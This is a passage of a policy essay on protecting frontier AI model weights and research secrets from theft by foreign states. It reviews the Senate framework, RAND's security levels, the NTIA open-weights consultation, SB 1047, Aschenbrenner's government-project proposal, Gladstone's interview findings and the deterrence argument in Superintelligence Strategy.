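Mowshowitz thought Gladstone had missed the best arguments against its plan, which were that governments often regulate badly and that large companies can learn to turn a regulator to their advantage. Gladstone had a better answer to concerns about competitiveness for its security rules than for the rest of the plan, because limits on training slow American companies, while rules that prevent theft stop foreign rivals from catching up with stolen American work.

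### Cybersecurity standards in a Senate framework

On 16 April, Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King proposed mandatory oversight that was narrower than Gladstone's. Their *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), reproduced by AGORA, covered only future models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development.

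Developers would have to tell an oversight body before training such a model and "adhere to cybersecurity standards to ensure models are not leaked prematurely or stolen". The oversight body could be a committee of existing agencies, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency. The senators did not specify how strong the standards should be, who would write them or what penalty a company would face for breaking them. The proposal went further on security than the Blumenthal-Hawley framework of 2023, which had no explicit security requirement.

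The framework also included a licence, but the licence would not have enforced the security standards. Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to show that the model had adequate safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. The evaluation would have considered only those safeguards, so a lab with poor security could have passed. Low-risk models could have qualified for open release, so the senators were not proposing that every developer keep its weights secret permanently.

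According to Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the framework was meant to protect national security while helping the American industry keep its lead over foreign adversaries. Romney called it a starting point for discussion, and the senators invited responses by 17 May. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, welcomed the framework in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) but wanted it to cover loss of control as well as misuse.

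### Why RAND's findings fit several policies

RAND tried to work out what a lab would need if it wanted to withstand a certain kind of attacker. It left government measures outside the study and stressed that its security levels were not a standard. It did not decide which models needed protection, or whether companies should act under regulation or voluntary commitments. The benchmarks for each level listed concrete measures, which made them closer to a prescriptive framework than to a flexible one, but RAND offered them for information only. In its 2026 study of algorithmic insights, RAND called the extended framework "intentionally descriptive rather than prescriptive".

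Officials could therefore use the same findings in very different policies. A laissez-faire government could let each lab choose its own security level. Under a partnership, security agencies could help with the parts of SL5 that companies find hardest. The Defense Department could buy only from labs at SL4, or Congress could require SL4 by law. A government-run project could build its facilities to SL5. A limit on how much data leaves a server works the same way in every case. But given RAND's findings, anyone who wants labs to reach SL5 without special help from the state would have to explain where else the labs could get that help.

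Gladstone's central proposals need a mandate. If competition stops labs from spending enough on security, as Harris and colleagues believed, a lab that voluntarily held back would risk losing ground to one that did not. Breakout time also depends on everyone following the rules, since a single unlicensed developer with enough chips could train a comparable model. RAND's measures protect a lab that adopts them even when its competitors do nothing, although a spy could then steal a similar model from a competitor. That risk is an argument for making security compulsory, but the argument's strength depends on how close the labs are in capability and how likely theft is. Some of Gladstone's ideas, such as funding safety research and planning for emergencies, would work without a mandate. The firm was flexible about which government office should do what.

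| Author | Asset protected | Role for government | Cost to developers | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Frontier model weights | Help with SL5; no position on legal duties | Restricted access, slower research, larger security teams | A thief could use a stolen model almost without restraint |
| Harris and colleagues (Gladstone) | Advanced models and the supply chain behind them | Mandate, with licences, liability and emergency powers | Limits on training, compliance costs, lawsuits and criminal penalties | Foreign states could weaponise stolen models; labs could lose control |
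| OpenAI | Weights and customers' data | Partnership on research and standards | Investment in new hardware, data centres and audits, at each lab's discretion | Sophisticated attackers want the technology, and models must stay online to be useful |
| Romney, Reed, Moran and King | Future models above 10²⁶ operations | Mandate, with cybersecurity standards and a separate release licence | Notification, security compliance and evaluation before release | Adversaries could misuse models for biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear attacks |

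## 2024: the case against security mandates

Gladstone and the four senators wanted the law to require labs to secure their models. Opponents of such requirements made their case in two disputes in 2024, one over a federal consultation on whether developers should remain free to publish their weights and the other over a California bill that would have required the largest developers to protect theirs. They objected to the government setting the requirements, but rarely defended weak security itself.

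### The consultation on open weights

In his executive order, Biden had asked the Commerce Department for advice on powerful models whose weights anyone can download. The department's internet policy agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), invited comments in February 2024. Most of the questions in its request, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, were about the risks and benefits of publishing weights, but a few were about keeping them secret, including which storage practices might be necessary to prevent "unintentional distribution". NTIA received 332 comments and quoted many of them in its July report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

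OpenAI (2024) explained why control of the weights mattered. Working with Microsoft, it had caught state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and disrupted their operations. It could not have done so if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines. The same would be true of hackers who had stolen the weights, but OpenAI did not discuss theft or storage. It used the example only to explain why it sold access to its best models instead of publishing them.

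Meta asked for common standards for risk assessment and argued that wide availability of American open models served the national interest, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*. Meta also wanted officials to judge open models by their marginal risk, the harm they add beyond what closed models and older technology already allow. One can apply the same test to theft by asking what a spy could do with a stolen model that they could not do with the best published one.

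The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) told NTIA to be wary of general claims about the dangers of open models, especially from AI companies that wanted protection from competition. In a passage NTIA quoted, a16z argued that dependence on a few closed models was itself a security risk, because an attack that compromised one could have widespread effects. This is a good argument for having several suppliers, but it has little to do with theft, since copying a model's weights does not disrupt the service for its customers.

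Two free-market institutes went further. The Reason Foundation's *AI model openness is a question for the market, not regulators* (2024) states its position in its title. In *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)*, written for the Abundance Institute, Chilson and Whitehair (2024) argued that the law should punish people who misuse AI and treat open and closed models alike, but they did not mention stolen weights. The Abundance Institute was building its own tools on an open model from the French company Mistral.

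Microsoft warned that precautions would sometimes fail, and that one possible result was a foreign state stealing an advanced model. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) disagreed with a16z and recommended keeping the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), written for a different NTIA consultation, proposed evaluations and an auditing framework that government agencies could implement. The company's views on a binding law became clearer in California.

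NTIA concluded that the evidence was too weak to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the technology, set thresholds for particular risks and act if a model crossed them. Officials would carefully track closed models and require audits where appropriate, because open models tend to acquire the same abilities after a delay, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway".

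None of the recommendations required anyone to guard unreleased weights, yet the plan depended on someone guarding them. If a thief posted a closed model online, officials would immediately lose the time the plan assumed they had. If a foreign intelligence service stole the model and kept quiet, officials would go on believing they still had that time.

### SB 1047

In February 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to place a direct legal duty on AI developers to secure their models. The legislature passed an amended version in August. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, and some expensive modifications of them.

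Before training such a model, a developer would have had to put in place "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" to prevent unauthorised access, misuse, and unsafe modification after training. The protections would have covered the model and any modified versions that the developer controlled. They would also have had to be appropriate to the model's risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". Advanced persistent threats are well-resourced groups, often working for a state, that stay inside a network for a long time.

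The bill therefore named the attackers at the top of RAND's scale but not a security level. Lawyers could have argued over whether "reasonable" protection against Chinese intelligence meant SL3 or SL5. The bill also required developers to report a theft of weights to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. If a violation killed or injured people, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, or up to 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, the first penalty could reach $10 million.

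The same bill required a written safety protocol, risk assessments, yearly independent audits and the ability to shut a model down. Most of the opposition was to these parts and to the liability that came with them:

- a16z objected that the bill's thresholds were arbitrary and could change, which would burden start-ups. The start-up investor Y Combinator organised a letter against the bill from founders.
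- Meta argued that the bill relied on standards that did not yet exist and would discourage developers from publishing models, because they could be liable for what other people did with them.
- Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in *Fortune* that the shutdown requirement would make programmers reluctant to build on open models that might disappear.
- OpenAI wanted Congress to set the rules and feared that a state law would slow innovation and drive talent out of California.

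Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any particular provision, and that the bill mostly required what the big labs had already promised to do. The bill would also apply to any company doing business in California, so a company could not avoid it by leaving the state. On Li's point, amendments had limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, supported the security provision specifically, arguing that an adversary's theft of a powerful system would endanger everyone. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also backed the bill.

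Anthropic first asked for changes, including a stronger focus on deterring harm and less enforcement before harm occurred. After the August amendments, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He warned that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and called for rules based on evidence about what models could do. He did not criticise the cybersecurity duty. His objection to a cost threshold is also weaker for theft than for safety testing, because a foreign government would save the most by stealing the most expensive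 models. A year later California passed a narrower law, SB 53.

### Three kinds of opponent

Opponents of security mandates reached similar conclusions for different reasons. Accelerationists value faster technological development for its own sake. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon helped found, treats the growth of intelligence as a good that nobody should hold back. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, argued that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. On this view, a security rule that slows research does harm even if it costs companies nothing. A consistent accelerationist might not even object to a leak that sped up progress elsewhere.

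The free-market scholars Chilson and Whitehair argue that AI has too many uses for regulators to predict, whereas courts can see who used it to commit fraud or cause an injury. Their argument does not depend on the same belief about speed. They compare AI to electricity, where the law does not regulate power stations to prevent house fires caused by bad wiring. They allow for targeted intervention when someone identifies a specific market failure. Companies that publish model weights, such as Meta, have a commercial interest as well as a principle, because a rule that treats distributing weights as a danger threatens their business more than OpenAI's.

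Some opponents of mandates still wanted the government involved as a partner. OpenAI strongly supported the voluntary work of the US AI Safety Institute and wanted officials to bring security experts together to agree on the main cyber threats and build tests for them. Meta asked for common standards, and the Reason Foundation wanted the government to cooperate with industry on evaluation. In March 2025, many of the same groups made similar requests to the Trump administration.

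### Does openness win the race?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (July 2024) that America's adversaries are good at spying, that a model fits on a portable drive, and that most technology companies could not stop a determined thief. He concluded that closed development would leave a few large companies and hostile governments with the best models, while start-ups and universities went without. Open development, he argued, would let many more people improve the technology, so America would be more likely to stay ahead.

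RAND's findings support the claim about spies, but security can help even when it isn't certain to stop them. A theft takes effort and may fail or come late, whereas publishing a model's weights gives every government a copy on the first day. In a comment that NTIA quoted, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said leading Chinese labs had used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to build models of similar quality. NTIA also warned that published weights could help rivals get around export controls on chips.

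The value of secrecy depends on how far closed models are ahead of open ones. The Center for AI Policy estimated the lead at about a year and a half. Stability AI, which publishes models, pointed out that one open model took about 28 months to approach GPT-2, but another took only eight to rival GPT-3.5. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, expected rising costs and secrecy to widen the gap again. If the lead is eight months, a successful theft saves a rival at most about eight months, and possibly much less if another theft or publication soon follows.

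"Winning" is also ambiguous, since it can mean attracting the most users or building the most capable model. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, from a16z, later reported that Chinese open models had accounted for up to 30% of all AI use in some weeks of 2025, and acknowledged that America's closed systems might still lead the world. The usage figure supports the claim that openness wins users, but it does not show that openness produces the most capable model, which is the one spies most want.

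A company that publishes some models still has unreleased ones to protect, and a theft would take away its choice of whether to publish them. Opponents are right that a badly written mandate could prevent publication. SB 1047's wording on "unsafe post-training modifications" gave them some reason to worry, since anyone who downloads a model can modify it. The dispute continued in 2026, when Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter that a16z also signed, argued that relying on closed models is not inherently safe because attackers can breach them.

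### Do owners already have enough reason to protect their models?

The market argument against mandates is that AI companies will buy about the right amount of security without being told to. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model loses much of its advantage if a competitor gets a copy of the weights, and customers will leave a supplier they do not trust. The company also knows its own systems better than a regulator does.

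Commercial incentives work well for protecting ordinary trade secrets, but they give a company no reason to pay for preventing the harm that a stolen model could do to the public. Reputation is a weak substitute if, as many of RAND's experts believed, most attacks by the best-resourced states stay secret, because customers cannot punish a company for a failure they have not heard about.

Punishing misuse afterwards does not solve the problem either. Chilson and Whitehair want the law to penalise whoever commits the crime, but an American court can do little to an officer of China's Ministry of State Security. Theft by a foreign state therefore looks like the kind of specific market failure for which they allow an exception.

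In a public argument with the investor Vinod Khosla in March 2024, Andreessen compared lab security to Swiss cheese and said he assumed that China was downloading American labs' research and code every night. He meant to show that nobody really treated AI like the atomic bomb. But if he was right about the labs, the owners' incentives had failed to protect their property, which weakens his own side's case against mandates.

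### Do compliance costs protect the incumbents?

Some security costs don't depend on a company's size, so a mandate raises a newcomer's costs proportionally more. At RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3), for example, the minimum of two dozen security staff would be nearly a quarter of a lab with 100 employees, while a lab with 2,000 would need only a twentieth. Large labs may welcome regulation because it keeps competitors out.

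A training-cost threshold removes much of the problem. SB 1047 exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train, which left out nearly all start-ups. OpenAI had made the same argument in its comment on risk assessments, which it said cost a small fraction of the budget for a very expensive model but could take a large share of the budget for a small one. Governments can also bear some of the fixed costs, for example by vetting hardware suppliers for everyone.

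The objection still has some merit as training becomes more expensive. If a developer spent $30 million on a training run and its costs rose 3.5-fold a year, the pace Epoch AI found at the frontier, it would pass $100 million within about a year. It could then face the same duties as Google with a fraction of Google's staff. But the suspicion about motives does not fit the record well, since Google and OpenAI both opposed SB 1047.

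### Can a government that loses its own secrets protect anyone else's?

One argument against mandates is that a government that cannot protect its own most sensitive files should not tell companies how to protect theirs, and that any information it collects about lab defences becomes another target. Soviet spies got inside the Manhattan Project. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on more than 20 million people, and in 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA.

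These failures are good evidence that even very careful organisations lose secrets to capable opponents, but not that labs would do better alone. The NSA knows how foreign services break into networks because it watches them and does similar work itself, and a start-up cannot buy that knowledge. A mandate also need not give the government the weights. SB 1047 would have left each company in control of its own systems.

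The warning about creating new targets is harder to answer. A database describing every lab's defences would be very useful to a spy, so a regulator should collect as little detail as it can and inspect the rest on site. The warning applies most strongly to a government-run project, where a single failure could expose everything.

### From guarding weights to controlling research

The last objection is that a security law would give the state control over research through a series of steps that each sound like security. Officials would have to decide which models are dangerous enough to need protection, then who may work on them, and then which results are too sensitive to publish.

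During the 1990s the US government classed encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. In *Bernstein v. US Department of State*, a federal court held in 1996 that source code was protected speech. Chilson and Whitehair argue that model weights deserve the same protection because weights also communicate information to a computer. They add that strong encryption spread abroad despite the controls, and that President Clinton eventually took commercial encryption off the munitions list.

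A duty to prevent theft protects what a company has chosen to keep secret, whereas the encryption rules stopped people from publishing what they wanted to publish. The free-speech argument therefore applies to a ban on open weights but hardly at all to a requirement to secure servers. Foreign programmers could also easily write their own encryption, because it needed no billion-dollar training run.

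Legislators could reduce the danger by passing a security duty separately from safety testing requirements, limiting it to unreleased models above a cost threshold, and giving the regulator no say over what a lab trains or publishes. SB 1047 combined the two, which made it harder to support one without the other. Even a narrow law could restrict research if it covered algorithmic insights as well as weights. If a government required RAND's highest security level for those insights, that level's limits on travel and remote work would regulate how scientists live and whom they can talk to.

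## Situational Awareness and proposals for a government-run project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays on the next decade of AI. He thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do skilled intellectual work at least as well as people, was plausible by 2027, and that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would follow soon after. If so, he argued, the labs already held some of the country's most important military secrets and could not protect them. Gladstone had asked for a regulator three months earlier, but Aschenbrenner expected the government to end up in charge of developing AGI.

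Aschenbrenner graduated top of his class at Columbia University at 19 and worked for a charity run by the founder of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed. At OpenAI he joined the team studying how to control AI systems smarter than people. The company fired him in April 2024. By his account, reported in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document that OpenAI considered sensitive. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) notes that he had also written an internal memo criticising OpenAI's security.

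Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund alongside the essays and gave it the same name. Son (2026), in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, reported that its assets fell from $45 billion to about $10 billion in July 2026, when chip stocks dropped and lenders demanded more collateral for bets made with borrowed money. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*, described a new $400 million bet made within days of the losses. Aschenbrenner has since explored a relaunch that would again use borrowed money, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. The fund gave him a financial reason to persuade people that AGI was close. Its losses are not evidence about lab security, because a fund with large debts can fail after a few bad weeks in the stock market.

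### From leaking secrets to a state project

The security argument has five steps, and they are different kinds of claim:

1. Algorithmic insights need strong protection years before weights do (partly a forecast).
2. The labs' security is far too weak to stop a capable state (an observation, mostly from insiders).
3. Competition prevents any one lab from fixing this alone (economic reasoning).
4. Only a state can protect a lab from another state's all-out effort (expert judgement, plus a forecast that China will make the effort).
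5. A government project will be under way by 2027 or 2028 (a forecast).

Aschenbrenner thought stealing GPT-4's weights would do little for China without the methods used to train it. He worried instead about the weights of a future model that could do AI research, since a thief could immediately set it to work on building its successor. But the labs were already developing the methods for such a model in 2024, and he predicted they would make the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months and promptly leak them to China.

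Aschenbrenner measured the value of these secrets in computing power. He estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year, which is close to RAND's later figure. At that rate, a rival cut off from two years of progress would need about ten times as much computing power to keep up. He guessed that export controls on chips raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold, so one year of leaked methods could cancel the controls' effect.

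These sums assume that American labs are years ahead, which he expected because they had stopped publishing their advances. A lead that long now looks doubtful. Harris and Harris point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek used three fairly simple techniques to make its V3 model more than ten times as efficient, and then published them. At the end of 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models trailed the leading American ones by months. Spying may partly explain why the gap is so small, but secrecy cannot preserve a lead if the rival can make the same discoveries itself.

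The best evidence in *Situational Awareness* for the second step is a criminal case in which a Google engineer copied AI code into a note-taking application, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. He was not immediately caught. Google DeepMind also placed itself at level 0 on its own security scale, where level 4 was the minimum for having a chance against the most capable states. Much of the rest is Aschenbrenner's impression. He thought that thousands of people across the labs could see the most important secrets, with hardly any background checks, and he quoted Andreessen's assumption that China was getting nightly downloads from the labs.

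The third step is a collective action problem. Suppose strong security slows research by 10%. A lab that adopts it alone falls behind its competitors, but if every lab adopts it, the country keeps 90% of its progress as a lead over China instead of giving it all away. This assumes that spies steal everything from insecure labs and nothing from secure ones. Even if they stole only half of the insecure labs' progress, the country would be better off accepting the 10% slowdown. A former OpenAI researcher later told Harris and Harris that the company's leaders probably knew about the spying and didn't care, because they expected little punishment for bad security and would lose their chance at power if they fell behind.

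Aschenbrenner thought companies could greatly improve their security on their own. Some trading firms protect strategies that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation, and he believed labs could use similar practices against ordinary industrial espionage. He expected these practices to fail once China made AGI its top priority and assigned thousands of people and billions of dollars to stealing it. The fourth step depends heavily on one estimate from an unnamed security expert, who told him that China would probably still get the weights after an all-out private effort, and that reducing the chance below 10% would require, more or less, a government project.

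He named RAND's study as the best public guide to the necessary defences and gave examples:

- data centres with no outside connections, guarded like the most secure military bases, for running models as well as training them;
- hardware encryption, and close checks on everyone who supplies equipment;
- all researchers working inside a SCIF;
- security clearances, integrity tests, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave;
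- strict separation of information between groups of staff;
- approval from several people before anyone runs code;
- tight limits on outside software and services, as on top-secret networks;
- continual test attacks by the NSA or a similar body.

Aschenbrenner wanted SCIFs for all research staff, and not only for people handling the weights, because he also wanted to protect what researchers knew.

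In *IV. The Project*, he predicted how the government would get involved. Around 2026 or 2027, frightening demonstrations of AI and perhaps the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs would alarm Washington. The leading labs would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He called this mainly a prediction, but also the only sane option.

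Aschenbrenner compared the likely arrangement between the government and the labs to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and did not think nationalisation was necessary. But Boeing can turn down a defence contract and keep selling airliners, while a lab under pressure to merge "voluntarily" may not be able to refuse. If labs can't refuse, the project is government-run regardless of who employs the researchers.

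### Timelines, emergencies and private security

In the Lawfare article *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) disputed the forecast behind Aschenbrenner's urgency, arguing that models could not reason reliably, invented facts and might run out of good training data, and that Aschenbrenner had mostly assumed researchers would solve these problems. Kannegieter noted that the best model scored 43% on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which people averaged 84%. In a survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that work such as their own would be automated by around 2060.

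The evidence about what models could not do is now out of date. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026 on a harder successor to those puzzles, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. Kannegieter's policy argument has held up better. With an extra decade, governments would not need desperate measures such as nationalising labs or keeping out foreign researchers, which could stifle the research that makes AI safer. Longer timelines weaken the case for a crash project much more than the case for background checks. Governments would still need to start early on secure buildings and hardware.

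Kannegieter also warned that leaders who believe in an existential race can justify almost anything, citing the red scares and the Vietnam War. Other critics developed this point using securitisation theory from international relations, in which an issue becomes a security emergency when someone influential declares it a threat to survival and the audience accepts extraordinary measures. Aschenbrenner said he was only describing an approaching race with China. The critics replied that his description could help start one, because if each country believes that coming second means defeat, neither can safely slow down or cooperate. They compared this with the great powers' failure to put atomic energy under international control in the 1940s.

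The criticism applies more to the proposed project than to lab security. A country can want to protect its secrets without being in a race, and the Google engineer copied the code before Aschenbrenner wrote about the subject. But Aschenbrenner used the race to justify strong security, so officials who accept his case for security may easily accept the race as well.

In *Situational awareness on A(S/G)I*, a libertarian reply, Bednar agreed that progress was fast and unstoppable but did not want an army in charge of it. Bednar preferred that companies work in the open and argued that those wanting to keep secrets should pay for their own protection. Secrets this valuable would justify buying the best security available, which Bednar expected to be better than what a government provides for free. Aschenbrenner's example of trading firms partly supports this argument, but those firms mainly guard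 against competitors, and no company can buy the power to imprison people who leak.

### The Commission's Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study the security effects of economic ties with China, recommended in its annual report that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

Harris and Harris cite this recommendation as one of a growing number of calls for the government to secure AI research. Its two specific actions had more to do with speed than with security. Congress would give the executive branch money and authority for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Defense Department would give the AI industry's orders priority over those of other customers. The recommendation set no security level and did not say that the state should choose the research.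 Despite its name, it was closer to a very large procurement programme than to Aschenbrenner's merged lab. A company could have declined the contracts and continued operating.

### What Gladstone's interviewees said

Gladstone, which proposed the 2024 licensing plan, spent the next year studying how a superintelligence project could work. Jeremie and Edouard Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, former intelligence officers, lab researchers, data centre builders and constitutional lawyers. They published the results in April 2025, with many passages blacked out.

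Harris and Harris's most concrete findings were about buildings and equipment. In November 2024 they toured a data centre with former special forces operators, who quickly identified an attack costing less than $30,000 that could disable the $2 billion facility for at least six months. A fix would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. They also found a weakness in the small controllers that monitor servers and keep running even when the servers are off. One Taiwanese company makes about 70% of these controllers, so a spy who compromised its products could reach many data centres. Several teams had tentatively concluded that nobody could upgrade an existing data centre to the necessary level of security, which would mean building new ones.

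Their claims about spying were more dramatic and harder to check. Harris and Harris wrote that China had almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab, and advised the government to assume that China knew all the labs' algorithmic secrets. They relied mainly on the judgement of a former defence official with long experience in counterintelligence. Lab insiders had also told them that states were regularly stealing model weights. One researcher recalled a running joke that their lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because spies were probably taking everything.

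A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws that together would have let someone access the company's most valuable model weights and copy them undetected. The researcher said managers knew about both flaws and left them unfixed for months.

Nearly all of these people are anonymous, perhaps for good reason, so readers cannot tell how many independent accounts support each claim or whether unhappy former employees were more willing to talk. If the account is right, the two flaws made a theft possible at OpenAI, but they do not show that one happened there, let alone at every lab. The public cases that Harris and Harris cite include the Google theft and a Chinese group's attempt to trick OpenAI staff into giving up access. These cases are good reasons to take the threat seriously, but they do not justify the words "almost certainly".

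Staffing was an especially difficult security problem. A senior researcher at one lab estimated that well over half of its researchers were born abroad, and said that many were Chinese nationals. According to intelligence professionals, China's security services pressure people, including some American citizens, through their relatives and property in China. If the labs excluded everyone with such ties, they would lose many of their best researchers. Harris and Harris instead suggested better vetting and expanding a programme that the national laboratories already use to hire foreigners.

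Many of their recommendations would work without a national project. Intelligence agencies would regularly brief the labs on threats, the NSA would help all of them improve their defences, and the government would support faster private background checks. These measures mostly amount to a partnership between the government and the labs, though they would also let labs dismiss people who failed the checks.

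Harris and Harris also thought the Energy Department should own any government project, because it has experience with supercomputers, secure sites and nuclear weapons. But most of the energy, defence and security specialists they interviewed, including some in government, doubted that officials could run frontier research from day to day, because it moves too fast and needs quick decisions about people and money. Harris and Harris therefore wanted a public-private partnership in which the government supervised at a high level and closely monitored security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

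Cost was also a reason to keep private investors involved. The biggest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary spending. Harris and Harris wanted investors to keep paying for more capable models, in return for a share of the profits, and the state to pay for the security and oversight that investors had little reason to fund.

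### An argument for leaving data centres exposed

A month before Gladstone's report, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued against any such project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expected rival states to sabotage an attempt to dominate the world through AI before it succeeded. These states might start with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, bomb the data centres. The three called this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and believed it already described relations between the United States and China.

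Hendrycks and colleagues argued that a Manhattan Project would invite this response. Satellites would easily spot the site, and China would not wait for its rival to gain permanent superiority or lose control of a superintelligence. They directed this argument at the Commission, but they added the image of researchers gathered in a desert compound themselves. That image fits Aschenbrenner's proposal better. He ended *IV. The Project* with "See you in the desert, friends," and wanted a secure location and a trillion-dollar cluster.

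Hendrycks and colleagues still wanted labs to protect model weights from rogue actors such as terrorists, who could use a stolen model to make a biological weapon or attack computer networks. But they warned against hardening data centres to withstand attacks by rival states. If neither side can protect its data centres, each can stop the other from making a reckless bid for superintelligence. Strong defences would remove that check, and a rival might attack before the defences were finished.

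Harris and Harris agreed that the United States could not hide a superintelligence project, because it would use so much electricity, and that China would try to disrupt it, but they drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They wanted data centres that could survive sabotage, partly because an attack might force researchers to move the model to a less secure site, where spies could steal it. They also wanted the project to run offensive operations against its rivals from the start. In their view, private companies approaching superintelligence would provoke China just as much as a state project would. If that is right, the threat of sabotage is a reason to slow the race, or at least to think hard about how China will interpret new defences, but not a reason to prefer private labs.

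### Does protecting a lab mean running it?

Aschenbrenner wrote in *IV. The Project* that "security alone is sufficient" to require a government project. The expert whose estimate he relied on compared a private crash effort with something like a state project. There are options between the two, such as a private lab with cleared staff, regular NSA testing and a legal duty to meet a high standard. His reasoning has a gap because he gave no estimate of how often China would succeed against a lab like that.

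Most of the security measures that only a state can take don't require it to choose a lab's experiments. Intelligence officers can vet a researcher without knowing what the next training run should be. The state can prosecute spies and defend a building without owning what is inside. Private companies operate many American nuclear power plants, which have armed guards and screen their workers under federal rules. Dealing with competition between labs doesn't require a government project either. If no lab can slow down alone without falling behind, a mandate that binds all of them solves the problem.

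Securing a lab is harder to separate from directing its research at the highest security levels. Officials who decide which researchers may work together, who may see a result and whether a piece of code may run influence the research even if they never propose an experiment. Researchers who wait a year for clearance can't contribute to models built during that year. Harris and Harris wanted people with access to secret intelligence to decide how much speed to give up for protection against spies, which would give the state something like a veto. A veto can distort research badly, but officials who can stop a training run would still depend on others to design a better one.

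Merging the labs would reduce the number of sites to guard and people to watch. But it would also put all the secrets in one place, and a private contractor could run the merged lab.

Aschenbrenner's better reasons for state direction would still apply if the labs had perfect security. He didn't think any chief executive should command a technology as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and he doubted that competing companies would stop when a model showed signs of escaping control. Someone who shares these worries may well want the government to direct the research. Concern about Chinese spies alone is a good reason to support NSA testing, staff vetting and perhaps a legal duty to reach SL5, but letting the government decide what to build would need a further argument.

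## March 2025: what companies and institutes told the White House

On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's executive order on AI, President Trump ordered his advisers to write an AI Action Plan. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025), published on 6 February, gave the public until 15 March to suggest what the plan should include.

The notice listed about twenty topics, from chips and energy to education, without specific questions, and respondents could choose which to address. The two most relevant to lab security were cybersecurity in general and security throughout the development and use of AI, including "security against AI model attacks". The notice did not mention spies copying model weights, so respondents who wanted to discuss that had to raise it themselves.

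Officials also said they wanted a plan that would sustain American dominance in AI and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies, and they described Biden's order as having imposed such burdens. Given these views, it was a poor time to ask for a new legal duty.

Responses were limited to 15 pages and had to leave out confidential information. A company that didn't mention lab security may therefore have cared more about other issues, or may not have wanted to discuss its weaknesses in public. Respondents also had to let the government reuse their text without attribution, which makes it harder to tell who suggested a particular line in the eventual plan.

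By 18 March the government had received more than 8,700 comments, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, but officials had to review them before publishing them. On 24 April NITRD (2025), the federal research office that ran the consultation, posted the responses, which numbered 10,068 after it removed duplicates and irrelevant submissions. Respondents included AI developers, news publishers, business groups and, according to Just Security, the Center for a New American Security. The cybersecurity team at the R Street Institute (2025), a think tank that promotes free markets, also responded.

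### Anthropic's eight requests

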